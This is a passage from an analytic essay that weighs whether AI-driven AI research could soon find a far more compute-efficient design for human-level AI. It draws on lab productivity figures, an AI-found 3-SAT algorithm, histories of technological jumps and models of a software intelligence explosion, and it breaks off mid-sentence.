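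Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

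Seven weeks after Argon's release, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that the AI helps researchers design architectures, choose settings, generate training data and find bugs, and that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own.

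Both statements can be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the old rate. AI would then be a major factor in the progress without making the trend steeper. Still, a measured trend is better evidence than an interview remark about a run of new products.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code output | Code per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times as much |
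| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| METR's main public measure | Growth of a benchmark index, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind's index | Growth of its own capability index | No significant speed-up |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out why eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then grows by a factor of

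$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Researchers also need compute for experiments. On one estimate of how much labor contributes, research as a whole speeds up by

$$2.8^{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

So when the amount of code increases eightfold, research speed less than doubles. The speedup is even smaller if AI writes wordier code than people do, which Kwa thinks is likely.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the overall rate of AI progress to estimate how much AI helps researchers. Capability grows through both better algorithms and larger training runs. If the overall rate doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for the compute that experiments need, and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that AI must be making researchers' labor about ten times as productive.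 Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, but self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower.

A tenfold increase in research productivity could consist entirely of small improvements to the transformer. What the AI found therefore matters more to the prospects of a compact design than how much it raised productivity.

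### What AI has improved in AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an early example of automated search with LLMs. The LLMs propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made a basic operation in Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which reduced training time by 1 percent. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The multiplication method was a mathematical discovery, but the improvement to Gemini's training was ordinary engineering that didn't change the learning algorithm.

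In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy set an LLM agent to work on nanochat, the inexpensive model that matches GPT-2. The agent edited the training code, trained a small model for five minutes, and kept the change if the model predicted unseen text better. In about two days it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a model twice as deep, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 percent. The agent found, for example, that the attention step lacked a scale factor and that some of the optimizer's settings were poor. Karpathy had missed these problems despite working on the code for a long time, though a careful engineer could have found them.

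Some reported gains are much larger. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The company estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. However, a program that uses its processor poorly has a lot of room for such gains. Experts have spent years improving AI companies' own training code, so a 52-fold speedup there is unlikely.

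Another of Anthropic's experiments was closer to research on learning itself. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, and each method's score was the share of the strong model's lost performance it recovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. A team of Claude agents recovered about 97 percent. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a full-sized Claude model with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

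Many improvements invented by people have also shrunk as models grew. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned and compared about ten methods of adjusting a network's weights during training. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as the standard method for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. An automated search that tests ideas on small models will find many improvements that shrink in this way.

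The strongest case for a new principle comes from a search that used no LLM. In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead trained a second neural network to produce those changes, using many agents that played 57 Atari games. The resulting rule did better on Atari than the leading human-written rules and worked well on games that weren't used in the search. The agents also learned to predict quantities that standard methods don't use.

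This shows that a machine can discover a better way to learn. However, the rule consists of the weights of a neural network, so it is hard to read and isn't a compact design. The agents that use it are also conventional neural networks, and they still need far more practice than a person does. An earlier Google project, AutoML-Zero (2020), used evolutionary search to build programs from scratch out of basic mathematical operations. It arrived at small neural networks trained in the usual way, which was impressive, but the method was already known.

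AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent, the only two searches with public results for complete language-model training, cut training time by 1 percent and 11 percent respectively. Companies may have larger discoveries they haven't published, especially since Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of its algorithmic progress. But METR, which saw much of the redacted evidence, concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

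### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Mathematics provides a better test of whether a short, valuable idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, because computers can check proofs. The most relevant result of 2026 is about an algorithm.

3-SAT is a logic puzzle with $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition mentions three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition, or to show that none exist. The obvious method is to try all $2^n$ combinations, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

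Researchers had found much faster methods. An algorithm from 1985 needed about $1.618^n$ steps, one from 1999 about $1.334^n$, and one from 2019 about $1.307^n$, which is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 variables. But progress had become very slow, and all these methods were still exponential, so each additional variable multiplied the work by a fixed factor.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is some number $c$ greater than 1 such that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in fewer than about $c^n$ steps. Nobody could prove it, but it became a standard assumption in computer science. Researchers used it, or a stronger version, to argue that many other problems had no fast solution either.

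On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where $o(n)$ is a quantity that grows more slowly than $n$. For any $c$ above 1, the algorithm takes fewer than $c^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. The strong exponential time hypothesis is therefore also false, and results that depended on either hypothesis are no longer supported. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal Claude models had found the central algorithm on October 16, with no human input.

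The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So people could understand the idea, but they had failed to find it in 27 years, even though anyone who did would have become famous in the field.

This weakens the common objection that somebody would already have found a compact design if one existed. The history of 3-SAT especially undercuts arguments based on the slow progress of existing methods. Between 1999 and 2019, the base of the exponential in the running time fell only from 1.334 to 1.307. Progress was slow because of the methods people were using, not because the base was near a natural limit, as it appeared to be. The small gains from refining the transformer could have a similar explanation.

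A surprising theoretical algorithm isn't always useful, though. The bound $2^{o(n)}$ describes the running time only for large enough $n$. For instance, an algorithm that took $2^{100\sqrt{n}}$ steps would refute the hypothesis, but for $n$ below 10,000 it would be slower than trying every combination. A compact design has to work well with little compute, so the comparison is stronger evidence that undiscovered ideas exist than that they are the kind Byrnes expects.

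Earlier in October OpenAI had posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, but Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company had given its model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. For more than 90 percent of them, that attempt produced no solution or progress. Whether P equals NP, a much more famous question about the same kind of puzzle, is still open. Some problems stay open because nobody has had the right idea, and others because the thing people hope for doesn't exist. It's hard to tell which kind a problem is until someone solves it.

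### What happened to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, Byrnes compared AI with the Riemann hypothesis, imagining a critic who said the hypothesis would surely have been solved if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI. Byrnes replied that this might be true but wasn't certain. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled it.

The proof supports Byrnes's original point, since the long search had been failing even though there was something to find.

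But the critic has a point too. The hypothesis was settled soon after companies built AI that was very good at mathematics, and those companies have put far more effort into improving learning algorithms than into prime numbers. If a compact design were about as hard to find as that proof, one might expect the same AI to find it fairly soon. If several more years of serious searching found nothing, the comparison would start to count against Byrnes.

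### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

Patel argues that the kind of progress AI has made in mathematics will be even more valuable in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so one good new concept may matter more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies mainly want recipes that train better models, even if nobody understands why they work, so they would benefit greatly from a system that tries a huge number of ideas and connects work from distant fields, as LLMs have done well in mathematics.

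Patel uses the transformer as an example. Several researchers had seen the value of attention before Google's 2017 paper, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If the parts were already available, a system that kept trying combinations might have put them together sooner.

Curves fitted to experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply that a modern transformer is about 14 times as efficient as an LSTM at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in five minutes at about 40 percent of its peak speed. On this rough estimate, an automated search that tried a transformer with reasonable settings would have revealed the difference immediately, without a data center, even though the transformer's full advantage appears only in large training runs.

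Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more cautious in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They take the automation of AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's evidence has the same limitation because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). AI has also made some progress on judgment. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

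Research on learning algorithms falls somewhere between the two kinds of task. A computer can score a trained model automatically, but the score, unlike a checked proof, doesn't guarantee that the result will hold under other conditions. Claude's method for learning from a weaker model scored almost perfectly in the original experiment but made no clear difference in production. A company may have to train a model close to the frontier to find out whether an improvement helps frontier models, and it can't do that thousands of times.

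This problem should be much smaller for a compact design. If Byrnes's guess about training compute is right, the FLOP that went into GPT-6 Astra would be enough for nearly 400,000 full training runs of human-level AI. A company could then test candidates at full size instead of extrapolating from small models.

Recognizing a compact design still requires the right test. Karpathy's agent kept only changes that improved text prediction, so it would probably have discarded an early brain-like learner. Researchers could instead score candidates on how quickly they learn unfamiliar tasks, though an automated search would also exploit any flaws in that test.

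A partly complete design may also show no improvement. If a design needs five new parts, and four of them do nothing without the fifth, a search that keeps only immediate improvements will discard them all. This is a serious problem for the simplest automated searches, but less serious for an LLM that can work out why several parts would fit together. Claude found the central 3-SAT algorithm even though a proof checker also rejects incomplete proofs.

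### Byrnes's doubts after 2026

Byrnes doubted that LLMs would find the new design for two main reasons. He thought LLMs were the wrong kind of algorithm for long, open-ended projects, including inventing new scientific paradigms, and that no amount of further training would fix this. He also relied on the comparison with earlier research tools.

In mathematics, that comparison no longer works, because AI has come up with the central idea of a major result by itself, which no search engine or software library ever did. In AI research, Byrnes's view is easier to defend, because people still direct the most important work and the improvements are mostly small. But the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so a limit observed in October 2026 may not last long.

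Byrnes also thinks that more powerful AI will come mainly from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. That makes LLMs look more useful for the search, since they can run many small experiments. If Byrnes is right, LLMs could help bring about the breakthrough sooner even if they never produce the decisive idea.

The remaining doubt is whether AI can choose its own problems. People had stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis precisely long before any AI worked on them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or discover important new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. His reply holds for mathematics, but nobody has stated equally precisely what the core of intelligence is supposed to do.

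An AI searching for a compact design might not need to come up with the research question itself. People could give it a practical target, such as a program that starts with random weights, runs on one graphics card, and learns any of a hundred unfamiliar games as quickly as a person. The AI would then only have to find a method. So far, companies have mostly used their agents to improve the models they already sell. As long as that is true, the fact that agents haven't discovered a compact design is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

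## How often a new method overturns an old one, and what researchers expect

If there were a much cheaper way to build intelligent machines, somebody should have found it by now, because thousands of talented people work on AI and finding it could make someone extremely rich. People usually associate this objection with Paul Christiano, whose own version is more careful.

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already be very valuable, so companies would sell it and pay for improvements. On this view, weaker versions of a compact design should appear first and make money, and so far nobody is selling one. Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever engineers are trying to improve, which for AI is usefulness. He doesn't expect them to see a jump like the one that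 put humans far ahead of chimpanzees after little further evolution, because evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version nearly always exists, but denied that it has to be nearly as useful. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a pile of uranium and graphite that was almost critical and produced no useful power. He also asked which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, yet they produced very general abilities. This suggests that a small change to a mind's design can have a very large effect, whatever evolution was selecting for.

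These examples show that an unfinished version can be worthless, so the lack of weak products is weaker evidence against compact designs than it first seems. But the examples don't show how often unfinished versions are worthless for something as valuable as AI.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first two are weak evidence, because nobody was spending billions of dollars on luggage or bats. Bitcoin is a better match, because companies had been trying to create digital cash since around 1990, many of the necessary parts already existed, and the paper that combined them was nine pages long. Physicists didn't overlook nuclear chain reactions for long, since they discovered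 fission in 1938 and had a working reactor four years later. The 3-SAT algorithm that AI found in 2026 may be a better example than any of these.

### Jumps in the history of technology

A list of exceptions can't show how common they are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a more systematic search for sudden jumps by the research group AI Impacts, covering 37 or 38 technological trends (the post gives both numbers). For each trend, the group estimated how many years the advance from a new invention would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

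| Size of the jump | Clearly outside the earlier trend? | Events |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 years | Yes | 10 |
| 10 to 100 years | Yes | 5 |
| At least 10 years | No, because the trend was unclear | 48 |

About 32 percent of the trends had at least one jump from the top row, and these jumps made up 14 percent of all progress. The group mainly studied technologies that someone already suspected of jumping, so these figures are probably too high for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies and counts 12 big jumps, of which perhaps four would meet the stricter standard. That is 8 percent of the technologies, and the paper's author suspects that even this is too high.

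Nuclear energy is the only one of Byrnes's examples among the ten largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But Grace reports that they weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A compact AI design would have to be a jump in affordability, so the bomb is a poor precedent.

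Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a closer match. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a surprising material for it, and a year later a related ceramic superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. The earlier limit applied to the materials and mechanism that physicists understood, and the ceramics were a different kind of material.

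Other results favor Christiano. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged two large jumps each, while trends in other measures averaged 0.3. The two AI trends had no substantial jumps. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition, and progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of schedule stands out. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so.

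However, a century of progress is a much larger jump in a field that moves as fast as AI. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a century of progress is a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which nobody expects from any invention. The nearly 400,000-fold gap between GPT-6 Astra's training compute and Byrnes's guess for human-level AI equals about 12 years of progress at that rate, which is a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale. It would still be moderate at the much slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small budgets, but at tenfold a year it would be too small to count. The historical record therefore makes Byrnes's prediction unlikely in any given year, but the jump he predicts is less unusual than a factor of 400,000 suggests.

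### Why rival networks tie

Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, three alternatives to the transformer, have so far only matched it. If a much better algorithm were close to the ones in use, people trying such alternatives might have found it.

These networks differ from transformers mainly in how they remember earlier text. A transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a text of $n$ tokens requires about $n^2/2$ comparisons. Mamba instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it once per token. In simplified form,

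$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new token, $h_t$ is the memory after reading it, $A_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, and $B_t$ controls how much of the new token is added. The computation grows only in proportion to $n$, which is a great advantage for long texts, but details that don't fit in the memory are lost.

In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared Mamba models with transformers at a realistic size, using eight billion weights and up to 3.5 trillion tokens of the same text. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse when they had to copy from the prompt or learn from examples in it. A hybrid, with mostly Mamba layers and a few of the transformer's attention layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Nvidia now uses this kind of hybrid in its Nemotron 3 models.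 Mamba is a useful improvement, especially in running costs, but it became another part of a large trained network.

One explanation for the ties is that data and compute set the limit, and any reasonable network reaches it. The history of the LSTM supports this, since it suggests that networks with different kinds of memory can perform similarly. The LSTM fell far behind the transformer as training budgets grew, but xLSTM, a modernized version from a group that included one of the LSTM's inventors, is competitive again.

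The other explanation is that these networks share a weakness that no change to the memory would fix. There is also a selection effect, because researchers use the transformer as the target, keep many of its other parts, and rarely publicize a design that falls well short of it.

Comparing more networks of this kind can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict a tie. A better test would be to change what the network learns to predict, or how it gets its experience. The ties are good evidence that nobody will find a thousandfold gain by rearranging the layers of a language model, but Byrnes doesn't expect the gain to come from that.

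### Nine years since the transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate when the next method will arrive without knowing what it will be. He is answering people who conclude that AGI must be far away because they think LLMs can't become AGI.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Suppose a method will stand for $T$ years in total, and we happen to be looking at a random moment in that period. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has stood for $t$ years so far, it will be replaced within another $x$ years only if that fraction is at least $t/(t+x)$. The chance of this is

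$$1-\frac{t}{t+x}=\frac{x}{t+x}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important replacement within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. Within nine years it is 50 percent. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. Many people who expect LLMs to become AGI have similar dates in mind, so it is not much reassurance if AGI needs a new method.

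The formula is correct, but the answer depends on what one chooses to count:

| What has lasted | Since | 25% chance of an end within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models as the latest advance | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| AI research without a compact design | 1956 | 23 years | 70 years |

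The last row, which isn't in Alexander's essay, is arguably the most relevant here. Alexander is estimating when another advance as big as the transformer will come, and that advance could easily be another method that works best in a huge data center. The rule doesn't imply that the next advance will be enough for AGI, let alone that it will be compact.

The rule also assumes that we know nothing except how long the method has lasted. Alexander points out that the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and that AI will increasingly help them, so he treats the rule's dates as the latest to expect. That is reasonable if the extra researchers are looking for new methods. But François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because leading laboratories stopped publishing their research and LLMs drew attention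 away from everything else.

Alexander also claims that even after a new method is discovered, laboratories won't risk using it while larger LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects the laboratories to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress then to continue from the same point at the same rate. He says it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT mostly because companies had to build up to larger training runs, and that the chips are now in place.

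This describes the switch to the transformer fairly well, since the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, but it fits a compact design badly. Someone with a few graphics cards can try one without a laboratory's permission, and there is no obvious reason why an algorithm that uses a thousand times less compute would stop at the point where LLMs stalled. Grace's data also cast doubt on the "same rate" part. The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump.

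### What researchers expect

Most academic researchers seem to think something new is needed. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 researchers on the future of the field. They also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). About 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Academics made up 67 percent of the respondents and company employees 19 percent (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

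The question covers all current approaches, not just LLMs, but it doesn't define what counts as scaling them up. A respondent could expect AGI to need a new kind of memory, more reinforcement learning, or robots, and still expect it to require a giant data center, so the 76 percent figure doesn't measure support for compact designs.

Later surveys have mostly asked about dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

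Such judgments have a poor recent record. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers an earlier round, in which the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's system solved one within a year. Forecasters who gave low odds often said that the current paradigm couldn't produce the necessary conceptual breakthroughs, so they were wrong about what the method could do as well as the date.

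These misses are a good reason to discount the AAAI respondents' doubts about current methods. The misses are weaker evidence about whether a better method exists, because the forecasts were about how fast AI would improve, not how people would build it.

### The critics and their companies

Several of the best-known critics of LLMs helped to create modern AI, and some have raised a lot of money to try something else. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, told AFP that scaling up LLMs won't lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He left Meta later that year and now leads research into "world models" at the startup AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun called LLMs a dead end at a conference in July.

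A world model learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings. LeCun's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), doesn't try to predict every pixel of a video. One network turns the visible part $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, a second turns the hidden part $y$ into another list $e'(y)$, and a predictor $p$ tries to get from the first list to the second. Training reduces the error

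$$L=\lVert p(e(x))-e'(y)\rVert^2$$

The networks can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. But they could also reduce the error to zero by producing the same list for every video, so the training method has to prevent that. In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained a JEPA network with 1.2 billion weights on more than a million hours of video. After further training on just 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control robot arms picking up and moving objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

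AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Tech Times also describes papers published in May by LeCun's circle, which supported the theory behind what JEPA tries to learn but found that current models are still brittle. In September, AMI Labs' Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that such companies are keeping quiet to stop competitors from copying their plans, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge their progress.

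Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and one of the leading critics of LLMs, objects that they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He wants AI that learns continually from experience, as animals do. But he also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay arguing that general methods able to use more and more computation eventually beat clever designs built on human knowledge.

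Chollet's approach is closer to a compact design. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with a search for short programs. Chollet had created the ARC-AGI benchmark partly to expose what LLMs lacked, and LLMs have since scored above 90 percent on its first two versions. He regarded OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 as a breakthrough and not just a larger LLM. If he is right, a large trained network already uses a new method of the kind he wanted.

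Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that AI had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and is now returning to research. His main complaint is that models generalize much worse than people do. According to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), investors valued his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product or revenue. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by late August 2026 and seemed close to unveiling its first model. There were also unconfirmed rumors that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

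People have searched for alternatives to large trained networks much less than AI's total budget suggests. SSI and AMI Labs together have about $8 billion, while companies are spending hundreds of billions on computing hardware, mostly to train and run these networks. This weakens the claim that somebody would already have found a better method if one existed.

But these companies aren't relying on a cheap machine either. In July SSI secured access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A company looking for a compact design might still want many chips to run thousands of small experiments at once. It would need far fewer chips once it had found the design.

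## How fast a compact design could become superhuman

A company that found a compact design would probably own, or could rent, far more chips than the design needed. How soon it reached superintelligence would depend partly on how the design was found. AI systems might take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster, arriving at a compact design along the way. Economists have modeled this feedback loop in some detail. Or somebody might find an algorithm that needs very little further work, and then progress would be abrupt even without help from AI. Byrnes has made most of the case for this sudden jump, relying more on arguments about the brain than on data.

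### When a feedback loop speeds up

If an AI company automated all its research but couldn't get any more chips, better software would still let it run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it had, and they would improve the software further. However, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress would speed up if the first effect were stronger and slow down if the second were.

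Economists capture the balance in a number called $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If $W$ is all the research so far and $S$ is the efficiency of the software, then $S = W^r$. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research that AI can do in a month is proportional to $S$. The time needed to double $W$ is therefore proportional to

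$$\frac{W}{S} = W^{1-r}$$

and each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months. If $r$ is 2, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would fit into two years. (A real program would reach some limit first.) If $r$ is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, and progress fades.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this idea into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the day when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. From then on, each doubling of software takes

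$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the last. The new quantity $p$ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work and have to share the computers they use for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's central value is 0.3, at which twice as many researchers make progress only 23 percent faster.

They count any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers as one doubling of software, and assume that such doublings have recently taken three months. If automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11 days. Keeping $r$ constant after that gives these times:

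| $r$ | The 20th doubling takes | All 20 take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 years | 44 years |
| 0.8 | 31 days | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 11 days | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 6 days | 5.5 months |
| 3.6 | 16 hours | 2.6 months |

Whether $r$ is above 1 matters less here than the theory might suggest. A millionfold gain is twenty doublings, which would take five years at the recent pace. With $r$ at 0.8, progress slows throughout, but the gain still takes only about a year, mostly because of the initial speedup.

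Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, drawing their inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 |
| $r$ at that point | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The range for $r$ implies about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first. After that, $r$ is assumed to decline steadily to zero at the limit. With the median inputs, $r$ drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after roughly a 70-fold gain in training efficiency.

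In about 60 percent of the simulations, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20 percent it made at least ten years' worth. A "year's worth" is the progress AI made in a year at the recent pace, about half of which came from growth in compute. If compute stays fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years' worth of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress.

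Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. Closing that gap of four orders of magnitude would take about four years at the recent pace of progress. By their figures, the chance of that much progress in one year is between 20 and 60 percent. A feedback loop that began with LLMs could therefore produce an AI that learns as efficiently as a human brain. But the simulations extrapolate smooth trends and don't include the discovery of a radically different method. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years' worth of progress in one year would probably require such a method.

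### How well anyone knows r

The median of 1.2 is less reliable than it looks, because the adjustments behind it, though each is reasonable, are much larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1. The best data Davidson and Houlden had came from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to 4, because better algorithms also make AI more capable and because the data left out improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3, because a company with fixed chips can't keep running more experiments, and to 1.7, because its researchers can't move on to larger computers where nobody has looked for improvements yet. They lowered it again to 1.2 because people will already have found the easier improvements by 2030.

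The standard models also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would let some number of first-year students do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the original GPT models. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a chip can do on the research tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If capability doesn't improve, the people doing the remaining tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If it improves but efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

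To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do. After removing the part due to larger computers, Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45, well above 1.

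The return on efficiency is much closer. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives

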